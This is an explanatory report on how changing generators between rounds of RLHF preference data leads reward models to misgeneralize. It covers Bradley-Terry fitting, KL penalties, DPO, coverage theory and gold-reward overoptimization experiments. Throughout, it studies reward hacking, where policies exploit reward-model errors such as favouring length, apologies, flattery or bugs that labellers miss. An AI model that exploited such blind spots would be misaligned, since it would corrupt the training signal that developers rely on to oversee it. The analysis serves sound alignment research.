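# Distribution Shift Between Rounds of Preference Data and Reward Misgeneralization

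## How preference training proceeds in rounds

A large language model first learns to predict text, which makes it fluent but not good at answering questions or at refusing to help plan a bank robbery. Developers therefore train it further on preferences. People, or other language models acting as judges, compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and training makes responses of the preferred kind more likely. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It is useful because most people can tell which of two summaries they prefer, even though hardly anyone can write a formula for a good one.

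Developers usually run preference training more than once. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF in production as an ongoing process in which the preference data and the models built on it keep changing. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta trained five successive versions of one chat model, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports six rounds for its successor. *CharacterFlywheel*, by Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), describes fifteen versions of a social chat model for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Each round changes the model that writes the responses, so the judges see different responses.

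### One round, step by step

A round starts with prompts. Annotators may write them, or developers may take them from logged conversations with users. For each prompt, a generator produces two responses. The generator can be a single model, though it is often a mixture. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, drew summaries of Reddit posts from the current policy, the initial policy, the summaries that the posts' own authors had written, and several baselines. ("Policy" is the standard term for the language model in training, seen as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt.)

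A judge then marks one response as better, but these labels are noisy. Stiennon and colleagues' labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), from Anthropic, reports only about 63% agreement between researchers and crowdworkers.

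To get from noisy choices to a number, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model. Each response has a score r, and the chance that response A beats response B depends on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to about 88%. Since only the difference matters, adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities. A score of 4 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the score of another response to the same prompt.

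The reward model is the network that learns r. Developers typically take a copy of a language model and replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. For a prompt x with preferred response y_w and rejected response y_l, the loss is

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula gives to the judge's actual choice. If the reward model scores the preferred response two points higher than the other, the loss is about 0.13; if it scores it two points lower, the loss is about 2.13. Training lowers the average of this loss over the labelled comparisons only. The reward model will also score any other text, including text unlike anything a judge has compared, but no term in the loss depends directly on those scores.

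Next comes the policy. It generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (most often proximal policy optimization, or PPO) makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Nobody needs to read these responses. With no restraint the process tends to end badly: language models often drift into nonsense that happens to score well, as Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note in their survey. So developers usually subtract a penalty from the score:

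R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here π(y|x) is the probability of the response under the policy, π₀(y|x) is its probability under a fixed reference model (usually the one that policy training started from), and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the log term is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It preserves variety in the outputs, and it keeps them similar to the responses on which the reward model was trained. The second reason implies that the reward model may be unreliable on other responses.

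How much the penalty restrains the policy depends on β. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) restates the known result that the policy that maximizes this penalized reward gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). If β is 0.1, a one-point lead in score multiplies a response's odds against its rival by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Real training runs stop well short of this optimum, but a response the reference model would almost never write can become routine if the reward model scores it highly. Developers sometimes set β much lower. Bai and colleagues used 0.001 with a KL divergence typically below 100, so the penalty was typically less than a tenth of a point, and they suspected it was unnecessary.

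Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does without a separate reward model. Rearranging the formula for the optimal policy gives r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] plus a term that is the same for every response to the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only differences, so that term cancels, and the loss can refer to the policy alone:

loss = −log σ(β log[π(y_w|x)/π₀(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π₀(y_l|x)])

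In DPO, the policy learns directly from the comparisons and acts as its own implicit reward model. The basic form uses a fixed set of comparisons and never samples from the policy during training, but the policy still moves away from whatever generated the compared responses. Developers can also run DPO in rounds. For Llama 3, Meta trained its reward model on every comparison available so far and ran DPO on only the latest batches.

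### What changes when the cycle repeats

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) presents the repeated cycle as a short algorithm. In round k, the policy from round k−1 generates pairs of responses, and judges label them. The developer keeps all, a sample or none of the older comparisons and fits a new reward model. The developer then trains a new policy, starting from the original fine-tuned model, the last round's policy or a blend. From the second round on, the policy that generates the responses has itself been trained with an earlier reward model and reflects that model's mistakes.

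Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* that if the trained policy ends up very different from the original model, a reward model fitted to the original model's samples faces a large shift in the text it has to score. They therefore kept sampling from the policy as it changed, sent those samples to labellers, and refitted the reward model nineteen times after the initial fit. Meta gave the same reason for collecting comparisons from its latest Llama 2 models before each new round of tuning.

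In this literature, "online" can refer to either online sampling or fresh labels. Online sampling means training on responses drawn from the current policy, as PPO does. Judges may never have seen those responses, since the scores can come from a reward model fitted to comparisons of a much older model's output. Fresh labels are new judgments of responses from the current or a recent policy, and only they add evidence about what the judges prefer.

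A new round usually changes more than the generator. The prompts can change. Meta made them more complex as Llama 3 improved, and Nie and colleagues drew new ones from recent user traffic. The labellers can change too. Bai and colleagues did not keep their pool of crowdworkers fixed, and they noted that its quality had probably risen over the project, which made it harder to judge whether their repeated rounds had worked. The labelling instructions can also change. Nie and colleagues revised their annotation questions as the product gained features such as image generation and as new failures appeared. The same pair of responses can receive opposite labels under different instructions. For example, detailed directions for making a bomb might count as helpful under one of Meta's two sets of Llama 2 guidelines but are clearly unsafe under the other.

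If a reward model's accuracy drops between rounds, any of these changes could be the cause, and the remedies differ. When the instructions have changed, for example, the old labels record a standard that no longer applies, and sampling more widely will not update them. From here on, this report focuses on changes in the generator, where the prompts, judges and instructions stay the same but the responses differ. Some evidence supports this focus. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, found their reward model more sensitive to shifts in responses than to shifts in prompts.

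### The gold-reward experiment

Studying this with real people is expensive because someone has to label outputs from many points in training to find out whether a rising score reflects better responses, and then do it again for every variation of the set-up. In one such study, Stiennon and colleagues trained policies against a single reward model to different degrees and had people compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Light training improved the summaries, but heavier training made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

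The cheaper method replaces the human judges with a large reward model whose scores are treated as the true reward. Ziegler and colleagues tried something similar in 2019, using a classifier of product reviews in place of the human judge. The standard version comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which used the score of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold reward as preferred. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, holding back a tenth of the pairs for testing. Each smaller model's score is a proxy reward. They then optimized against a proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold rewards.

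The proxy reward went on climbing while the gold reward rose, peaked and fell. Training past that peak is overoptimization. For the simplest form of optimization, in which one samples n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, the gold reward followed

gold reward = d(a − b·d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy and a and b are fitted constants. The curve peaks at d = a/2b and is back where it started at d = a/b. Gao and colleagues settled on this formula using values of n up to 1,000 and then checked it at up to 60,000, where it held. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve, with b·log d in place of b·d.

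They attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to responses moving outside the proxy's training distribution. For example, if longer answers are always better among the labelled responses, the proxy may learn that longer is better without limit, and training will then lengthen answers long after the extra length has stopped helping. Ordinary noise in the proxy does not obviously explain the fall, because under the simple assumptions they analyse, noise would slow the rise in gold reward without reversing it. However, the distribution shift explanation is an interpretation of the curves, and they did not test it separately.

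The method has limits. Gold labels contain no random disagreement, unlike human ones. The gold and proxy models are networks of the same family and may make the same errors, which would make the gap between them smaller than the gap between a proxy and a person. The gold reward is correct by definition, so the method cannot capture cases where judges approve of something they should not. However, it gives a true score for every response at every stage of training, which no human study could feasibly collect. Wolf and colleagues used the same method, with a gold model of 7 billion parameters, to follow four successive rounds.

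### The claim as an argument

The claim is that changing the generator between rounds is a hidden cause of reward misgeneralization. A reward model misgeneralizes when it ranks responses from its training distribution well but ranks responses outside it wrongly. The argument for this claim has five premises.

1. Training moves the policy to responses that were rare in the labelled data. Raising the probability of high-scoring responses changes the mix, and the highest scorers need not have been common.
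2. The reward model's scores for those responses are extrapolation. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) gives this mismatch its own error term, separate from how well the reward model fits its training data. Collecting comparisons closer to the policy's own responses can shrink it.
3. Extrapolated scores are sometimes wrong in ways that training exploits. Casper and colleagues observe that a reward model tends to be inaccurate away from its data, and that this is exactly where the policy learns to go.
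4. The usual checks use old data and do not show the problem. For Llama 2, Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch as a test set. Such a set measures accuracy on the models that generated the batch, and the policy that will next train against the reward model does not exist yet.
5. Later rounds repair the error only for behaviours that get sampled and usefully labelled. A policy may never produce a response to which it gives a small probability, as *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) points out, and judges cannot compare what no model has written.

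Casper and colleagues stress that reward models can misgeneralize even from correctly labelled data, because many reward functions fit the same comparisons.

Some of these premises are more secure than others. The second follows almost by definition from the first, but the first is a matter of degree. Bai and colleagues found that reward grew roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence for much of training, and they suggested that the policy might mostly be selecting among responses the initial model could already produce. The third is easy to overstate, since extrapolation often works. Stiennon and colleagues' larger reward model, trained only on summaries of Reddit posts, agreed with people about news summaries 66.5% of the time, almost as often as people agreed with one another (66.9%). The fifth depends on how widely each round samples, which varies between developers. The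 following sections test each premise, beginning with what it would take for labelled responses to cover a behaviour.

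## What it means for feedback to cover a behaviour

Coverage measures how much a change of generator can magnify a reward model's mistakes. Suppose a reward model scores one kind of answer a full point too high and scores everything else perfectly. If the old generator wrote that kind of answer once in 10,000 responses, the mistake barely shows up in the labelled data. If the new policy writes it once in every five responses, the mistake occurs 2,000 times as often, even though the reward model has not changed.

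The basic quantity is the density ratio:

w(x, y) = π(y|x) / μ(y|x)

Here π is the current policy, as before, and μ(y|x) is the response's probability under the generator of the labelled data. A ratio of 50 means that the policy writes the response fifty times as often as the generator did. To get the reward model's average error on the policy's responses, one can take its errors on the generator's responses and weight each by its ratio. If w never exceeds some number C, then for squared errors e²

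E_π[e²] = E_μ[w · e²] ≤ C · E_μ[e²]

In the opening example, the mean squared error rises from 0.0001 to 0.2. This 2,000-fold increase matches the density ratio of the overrated answers.

When the labelled responses come from a mixture of models, μ(y|x) is the probability of a response under that mixture. If a tenth of the responses come from the current policy, then μ(y|x) is at least a tenth of π(y|x), so the ratio π(y|x)/μ(y|x) can't exceed 10. In later rounds, the labelled responses may come from the previous round's policy while the KL penalty still compares the new policy with the original fine-tuned model. A small penalty then doesn't show that the policy is close to the labelled data. The theory below assumes that the model generating the responses is also the reference model in the penalty.

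### Covering every policy, or only the nearby ones

Nobody knows before training which policy it will produce, so theorists usually state coverage for a set of policies. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) compares two such sets. Global coverage means that one constant, C_glo, bounds the density ratio for every policy, prompt and response. Local coverage means that a constant, C_ε, bounds the ratio only for policies whose KL divergence from the generator is at most ε.

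Global coverage is an extreme requirement. "Every policy" includes policies that always give the same answer, so C_glo must be at least 1 divided by the smallest probability the generator gives any response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or word fragments), there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens. At least one of them must have probability of about 10⁻⁴⁷⁰ or less, so C_glo must be at least about 10⁴⁷⁰. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to the theory of learning from fixed datasets, calls coverage of all policies "difficult to satisfy", which seems to understate the difficulty.

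A much weaker condition bounds the ratio for the best policy alone. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this does not require the data to explore everything. The best policy is unknown, however, so, as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, nobody can compute this coverage exactly from data.

Song and colleagues' main result separates DPO from reward modelling with online sampling. Let ε_r be the mean squared error of the learned reward on the generator's responses, and let the shortfall be the gap in true penalized reward between the best policy and the trained one. For both methods the guarantee has the form

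shortfall ≤ constant × C × √ε_r

For DPO, C has to be the global number, and there is no guarantee if global coverage fails. The local number is enough for a policy trained on its own samples against a separate reward model, as long as the reward model's scores stay within fixed limits.

A small example shows how DPO can fail. It has one prompt and three possible responses, A, B and C. The generator writes A and B equally often and never writes C, so all informative comparisons are between A and B. The true reward is 0.1 for A and 0 for B, and β, the strength of the KL penalty, is 0.1.

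1. By the formula for the penalized optimum, the best policy writes A 73% of the time, B 27% of the time, and C never.
2. Now consider a DPO policy whose implicit rewards for A and B are both 0.1 too low. Its mean squared error on the generator's responses is only 0.01.
3. Lowering an implicit reward by 0.1 divides the response's probability by exp(0.1/0.1), or about 2.7. A falls to 27% and B to 10%.
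4. The probabilities must add up to one, so the other 63% goes to C.
5. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the implicit rewards of A and B, which is the same as before. The loss is exactly as low for this policy as for the best one.

Since the reference model never writes C, a policy that sometimes writes C has infinite KL divergence from it, and its penalized reward is minus infinity. This is true whether C is a good answer or a terrible one.

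Online sampling closes this gap because it applies the penalty to the policy's own outputs. As soon as the policy generates C, the log ratio in the penalty becomes too large for a bounded score to offset. Song and colleagues show that if scores stay between −R′ and R′, the policy that maximizes the penalized score has a KL divergence of at most 2R′/β. The guarantee therefore requires coverage only within that distance.

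The theorem shows that the DPO loss permits a terrible policy, but a real optimizer may never find that policy. The minus infinity also depends on C having a probability of exactly zero, which language models rarely assign. The "local" neighbourhood can also be large. With scores between −1 and 1 and β at 0.1, the limit on the KL divergence is 20, and the penalized optimum may write some response e²⁰, or about 485 million, times as often as the generator did. The DPO policies in Song and colleagues' summarization runs reached KL divergences of 45 and 69. Online sampling also gives the reward model no new information about C and only adds a penalty for writing it.

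### Why a nonzero probability is not enough

If the generator gives every response nonzero probability, no density ratio is infinite. This is of limited help because developers label a finite number of comparisons, and a response that the generator could produce may never appear among them.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with four possible answers. The generator writes a safe answer worth 0.5 half the time, each of two rare answers with probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons, and otherwise an answer worth 0. One rare answer is worth 1 and the other 0. The learner is given all of this except which rare answer is worth 1. With 1,000 comparisons, there is about a 14% chance that neither rare answer appears in the data. Both possible reward functions then fit the data equally well, and the learner may pick the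 wrong one. If it does, and β is 0.05, the policy that maximizes the penalized score writes the worthless rare answer 96% of the time.

The behaviour from the start of this section has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the old generator and 1 in 5 under the new policy. Suppose the developer has 44,000 comparisons, each between two independent responses from the old generator. The chance that exactly one response in a pair shows the behaviour is 2 × 0.0001 × 0.9999, or about 1 in 5,000. So about 9 of the 44,000 comparisons are between a response that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't.

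Nine noisy labels are weak evidence. If labellers reject the behaviour 70% of the time, a majority of nine labels will still favour it about 10% of the time. The reward model could get all nine wrong and lose only 0.02 percentage points of accuracy on the full dataset. By contrast, 32% of pairs drawn from the new policy would compare a response that shows the behaviour with one that doesn't.

A small error in the reward model is also enough to produce the new policy. Going from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5 multiplies the behaviour's odds by about 2,500. By the formula for the penalized optimum, a score lead of 0.78 does that when β is 0.1. A reward model with that lead predicts that people prefer the behaviour 69% of the time, which is a fairly mild preference to infer from nine labels.

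The KL divergence gives little warning. Suppose the new policy differs from the old generator only in how often it shows the behaviour. Then

KL = 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.0001) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.9999) ≈ 1.52 − 0.18 = 1.34 nats

(A nat is the unit of KL divergence when using natural logarithms.) This divergence is tiny by the standards of preference training. Keeping the best of nine responses from the old generator gives almost the same KL divergence, but it can't make any response more than nine times as likely.

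| | Rare behaviour becomes common | Best of nine |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the old generator | 1.34 nats | 1.31 nats |
| Largest density ratio | 2,000 | 9 |
| Average density ratio under the new policy | 401 | 4.8 |

This is because KL averages the logarithm of the ratio. The logarithm of 2,000 is only 7.6, and the average combines it with the logarithms for the other four-fifths of responses, whose ratio is slightly below 1. KL can therefore be modest even when the gap in coverage is very large.

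Song and colleagues point out that the ratio for a response can be as high as roughly exp(KL/p), where p is the response's probability under the new policy, so the ratio can grow exponentially with the KL divergence. In this example the formula gives about 820, less than the true figure of 2,000, because it leaves out the negative terms from responses that became rarer.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove a bound in *The Coverage Principle* that allows for those terms. They study how well a pre-trained model covers good answers, but the mathematics applies to any two policies. Their "coverage profile" gives, for each number N, the share of responses with a density ratio of at least N. This share is at most KL / ln(N/e). With a KL divergence of 1.34 nats, at most 20.3% of the new policy's responses can have a ratio of 2,000 or more. In the example 20% do, which is close to the worst that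 this KL divergence allows. The limit is much looser for rarer behaviours. If the new policy shows a behaviour one time in twenty, the same KL divergence allows a ratio of more than a trillion.

Huang and colleagues prefer to measure coverage by the average density ratio under the new policy, shown in the last row of the table. The average error on the new policy's responses can be at most the square root of this ratio times the root-mean-square error on the old generator's responses. In the example, the ratio is 401, so the limit is about 20 times, and the error does grow by about that much, from 0.01 points to 0.2. The KL divergence gives no such limit, so they argue for a penalty based on the average ratio instead.

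### From responses to behaviours

So far this section has applied the density ratio mostly to single responses, which is too fine a measure for real text because almost every long response is new. A policy that makes each of the 200 tokens in a response just 5% more likely makes the whole response about 17,000 times more likely, yet a reader might see no change in the policy. The KL divergence has a related problem because it adds up over tokens. In a graph-reasoning task, Chen and colleagues found that it grew in proportion to response length, while the coverage profile stayed the same.

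A behaviour is better understood as a class of responses, such as all those that flatter the user or invent a citation. Its probability is the sum of its members' probabilities, and its density ratio is that sum under the new policy divided by the same sum under the old one. This is a weighted average of the members' own ratios, so if the class is too broad, its ratio can stay the same while the responses within it change. For example, a policy might refuse requests as often as before but switch from one-line refusals to long, moralising ones. The ratio for refusals would be 1, while the ratio for moralising refusals could be in the hundreds. There is no neutral way to draw the classes, but for preference data a reasonable rule is to split a class when people would judge its parts differently.

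Even when the ratio is low for the right class, the feedback may not show whether the behaviour is good. Feedback covers a behaviour only if the generator produces it, some labelled pairs contrast it with an alternative, and the labeller can judge the difference.

A contrast is needed because only differences in score matter in the Bradley-Terry model. If both responses in a pair flatter the user, the label provides no direct evidence about flattery. When a behaviour has probability p, a share 2p(1 − p) of independent pairs contain a contrast. That share is 50% when p is one half, about 2% when p is 99%, and zero when p is 1. A habit that appears in 9,999 out of 10,000 responses therefore produces as few contrasts as one that appears in 1 out of 10,000. The density ratio does not reflect this lack of contrasts. If the old generator and the new policy both end every answer with an offer of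 further help, the ratio is 1, but the labels contain no evidence about whether people want the offer.

The contrast also has to occur between responses to the same prompt. A model might always add a medical disclaimer to answers about health and never add one elsewhere. If half the prompts concern health, half of all responses contain the disclaimer, but no pair has one response with it and one without.

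Coverage also depends on whether labellers notice the behaviour. Suppose a policy writes code that works on ordinary inputs but fails on an empty list, and the labellers read the code without running it. Even if the old generator made this mistake just as often, and thousands of pairs contrast faulty code with sound code, labellers who never notice the fault will choose the faulty version about half the time, other things being equal. The reward model then learns from plenty of data not to penalise the fault. This is arguably worse than having no data, because more sampling will not correct the error and nothing in the data marks the reward model as uncertain. If the faulty code is also shorter and labellers like short code, the reward model may even learn to reward the fault.

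*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) alters a benchmark's prompts and responses without changing which response should win. In an extreme case, one test replaces Latin letters with lookalikes from other alphabets. The reward model receives different characters, but a human reader can't tell the two versions apart, so ordinary labellers could never teach the model to prefer one version, however many pairs they saw.

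### Coverage of features

A reward model can often be right about a response that no labeller has seen, because it scores responses by features that they share with others. Feature-based coverage accounts for this, while coverage defined by single responses or hand-drawn classes does not. *A Tutorial* sets out the simplest version, in which the data cover a response if the features of the data span every direction in feature space.

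Comparisons need a slightly different version, which comes from Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. They describe each response by a list of d numbers, φ(x, y), and assume that its true reward is a weighted sum of them. In a language model, φ would typically be the activations just before the last layer. For each labelled pair, let v be the difference between the two responses' features, and let Σ be the average of vvᵀ over the n pairs. Now take a new pair whose features differ by u. Leaving out constants, the error in the predicted score difference is at most

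√(uᵀ Σ⁻¹ u) × √(d/n)

The first factor is small when the labelled pairs often differed in the direction u, and it grows without limit as such differences become rarer. A feature that both responses share drops out of v, so it adds nothing to Σ. If a behaviour has its own feature, that feature's entry in Σ is the share of pairs in which exactly one response shows the behaviour. If the 1-in-10,000 behaviour has its own feature, the bound is about as loose as it would be with nine comparisons instead of 44,000, which is the idea behind effective sample size. If it shares its features with common behaviours, comparisons involving those behaviours also tighten the bound.

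Song and colleagues give a case in which shared features fully make up for missing comparisons. Three responses have the features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and labellers compare only the first two. The density ratio of the third response is therefore infinite for any policy that writes it. But the features change by the same amount from the second response to the third as from the first to the second, so a reward model that learns the first gap in reward also learns the second. If the true weights are 1 and 10, the rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10. (The paper prints the weights as 10 and 1, which would make the third response the worst.) This fails without shared features: when Song and colleagues treated each response as unrelated to the rest, DPO still raised the average probability of responses outside the data, with no evidence that they were any good.

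Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, measure this difference by comparing how much the features vary among the new policy's responses to a prompt with how much they vary among the old generator's. The result is never larger than the maximum density ratio. If the old generator in the three-response example writes the first two responses equally often and the new policy writes all three equally often, the result is about 2.7, while the maximum density ratio is infinite. Kim and colleagues mainly study how coverage changes over rounds, but they also prove that for any method limited to comparisons of the initial policy's responses, the number of comparisons needed can grow in proportion to this kind of coverage number. One weakness of the measure is that a new policy that always shows the behaviour would count as perfectly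 covered, because the behaviour doesn't vary among its responses. Kim and colleagues exclude such policies by assumption.

Feedback on familiar features may or may not cover new combinations of them. A linear reward model can score a rude but accurate answer even if its training data contained none, as long as politeness and accuracy varied separately in the labelled pairs rather than always together. Wu and colleagues found a similar problem in the mathematics questions of RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. In every pair, the correct response had its final answer in a box and the incorrect one had it under a heading. When they swapped the two formats, the accuracy of reward models fell from over 95% to as low as 73%.

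Suppose that correctness and the box are the only features, and that a reward model has learned from pairs like these. Every difference v is then (1, 1). The weights (2, 0), which reward only correctness, fit the labels as well as (0, 2), which reward only the box. On a swapped pair the difference is (1, −1), and the two sets of weights rank the responses in opposite orders. Although each feature is present in half of all responses, more pairs of the same kind could not distinguish between these weights. Wu and colleagues only suspect that the reward models had learned this pattern, since RewardBench is a test set and not the models' training data. The remaining 73% shows that the models were not relying on format alone.

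Even a new phrasing of an old behaviour, which should be an easy case, can lower a reward model's accuracy. The exact words may have an enormous density ratio, but the behaviour still belongs to the same class, and a person would judge the two versions alike. When Wu and colleagues had a language model paraphrase the prompts and responses, the accuracy of an ordinary reward model fell by about 5 points on chat and reasoning questions and by 12 points on safety questions. Some of the drop may come from the paraphrasing itself, since a rewrite can blur the difference between a good answer and a bad one. Still, a drop of 12 points suggests that the network does not always treat two phrasings as the same behaviour when a person would.

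Feature-based coverage is hard to apply to real systems mainly because its assumptions about features may not hold. Zhu and colleagues assume that the features are known and fixed, and that the true reward is a weighted sum of them. But training usually changes the features along with the weights, and the features may leave out something that people care about. A reward model with no feature for sarcasm would represent a sarcastic compliment much like a sincere one, so feedback on sincere compliments would make sarcastic ones look well covered.

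## How reward models score responses outside their training data

How large a reward model's errors can be on responses unlike its training data depends first on whether the model can represent the true reward. If it can, training on more comparisons of old responses will eventually correct its scores for new ones, as long as the old generator sometimes produces them. Otherwise, the model that best fits the old responses differs from the one that best fits the new ones, and more old data won't remove this difference.

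### When the reward model can represent the true reward

Suppose some setting of the reward model's parameters reproduces the true reward exactly, and judges choose as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts. The expected loss on a pair is lowest when the predicted chance of preference matches the real one. The true reward matches it on every pair, so it minimizes the loss whichever generator wrote the responses. Changing the generator affects how fast the reward model learns about each kind of response, but not the scores it converges to.

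In linear models, the error left by finite data depends on feature coverage, as in Zhu and colleagues' bound. *Q-MMR* (2026) points out that the extra factor of √d, where d is the number of features, drops out for the average over all test inputs, because the estimate has to be accurate in only one direction in feature space. With 4,096 features that factor is 64, so estimating a new policy's average reward is much easier than scoring all its responses correctly. Policy training does not benefit from this reduction, because it searches many possible policies for one that scores well.

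Convergence can also be very slow. For the behaviour that appears once in 10,000 old responses, about nine of 44,000 comparisons are useful. Cutting the error tenfold takes a hundred times as many comparisons, or 4.4 million. About 2,750 comparisons of the new policy's responses would provide as many useful pairs as those 4.4 million.

### When it cannot

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows why unlimited old data is not enough in the second case. A reward model with parameters θ has average loss L_old(θ) on pairs from the old generator and L_new(θ) on pairs from the current policy.

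1. Let θ_old be the parameters with the lowest L_old, and θ_new the parameters with the lowest L_new.
2. As the number of old comparisons grows without limit, training brings L_old down to its minimum, so the fitted reward model does as well on old pairs as θ_old.
3. By the definition of θ_new, L_new(θ_old) ≥ L_new(θ_new).
4. The two sides are equal at the first training step, when the policy is still the old generator. After that the left side is generally larger. Neither side depends on the number of comparisons, so more old data can't shrink the difference.
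5. The policy trains on these scores, so its updates are generally off target too. It may never reach the best policy, even with unlimited labels and unlimited training.

Statisticians call an estimate inconsistent if it fails to converge on its target however much data it gets. Most of the argument holds by definition, but step 4 holds only "generally". If the reward model can represent the true reward and the old generator can write every response, θ_old and θ_new give the same scores. Ackermann and colleagues assume that the true reward usually lies outside what the network can represent. Their derivation does not establish how large the difference in scores is, and it could be too small to notice. A reward model that reached θ_new could still be wrong, because θ_new is only the best available approximation to the true reward.

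A small example shows that the difference can be large. Answers are short (100 words), medium (200 words) or long (300 words). Short answers leave something out and long ones are padded, so the true reward is 1 for medium answers and 0 for the others. The old generator writes short answers 50% of the time, medium ones 49% and long ones 1%. The reward model can use only length, and its score is w for every hundred words.

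With unlimited old comparisons, the best-fitting w is about 0.88, because nearly all the informative pairs compare a short answer with a medium one, and in those pairs the longer answer is better. The reward model correctly ranks 98% of the old pairs whose answers differ in quality, but it misranks every pair of a medium and a long answer. For a policy that wrote only medium and long answers, the best-fitting w would be −1.

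The table shows the policy that maximizes the penalized score for different values of the KL penalty strength β, with scores shifted so that a short answer gets zero.

| β | KL divergence (nats) | Share of long answers | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 1% | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 3% | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 9% | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 63% | 1.44 | 0.37 |
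| 0.1 | 4.5 | 99% | 1.76 | 0.01 |

The proxy reward rises throughout training. The true reward rises while training mostly replaces short answers with medium-length ones, then falls once training replaces medium-length answers with long ones. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls this kind of misfit "decision-dependent", because optimizing the policy changes where the reward model has to extrapolate.

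If the reward model has one more feature, which marks answers of over 250 words, it can represent the true reward exactly, and training on the same data will correct it. Among 44,000 comparisons, about 430 compare a medium answer with a long one, and the medium answer wins about 73% of them. So in this example the generator did produce long answers, and the original reward model failed because it lacked the feature it needed to learn from those comparisons.

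Ackermann and colleagues give a two-dimensional example. Each "response" is a point in a square, the true reward is a bumpy surface, and the initial policy picks points around the centre. The reward model is a network with a single hidden layer of four units, far too small to fit the whole surface. It ranks pairs well near the centre, but its accuracy drops quickly as the policy moves away, and the true reward rises and then falls. When they refitted the network to the same labels, giving more weight to points that the current policy favours, training continued to a nearly optimal policy, so the old labels already contained the information that the first fit had missed.

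Length is a realistic choice of feature. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that long responses are overrepresented among the preferred responses in preference datasets, and *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds rank correlations of 0.37 and 0.27 between score and length in two open reward models. Some of that correlation may be justified, since longer answers are often better. But Gao and colleagues mention that they had seen optimized policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. Reward models can also favor other features. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that had learned to score apologies highly.

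Correcting for length alone may not help much. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) added a length correction to DPO and still saw overoptimization, possibly more of it. They also found that length explained more of the implicit reward in a model with 1 billion parameters than in models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. This fits the idea that lower-capacity reward models rely more on simple features.

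### Why size does not remove the problem

Part of the second case remains however large the reward model is, because it comes from the Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose people prefer A to B 70% of the time, B to C 70% of the time, and C to A 70% of the time, as can happen when different judges care about different qualities. No set of scores reproduces all three preferences. The best fit puts A 0.85 points above B if the old generator almost never writes C, but gives all three equal scores if a new policy writes them equally often. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a four-response case in which comparisons between two classes favor one class, yet the best Bradley-Terry fit gives that class the lower average score.

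Large networks can fit the same finite set of labels in more ways than small ones can, and training produces only one of those fits. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compares 25 reward models that performed about equally well on familiar responses. Their scores diverged on unfamiliar responses, and differed more when the underlying language models came from different pretraining runs. A reward model's score for a new response therefore depends partly on chance differences in pretraining that are unrelated to anyone's preferences.

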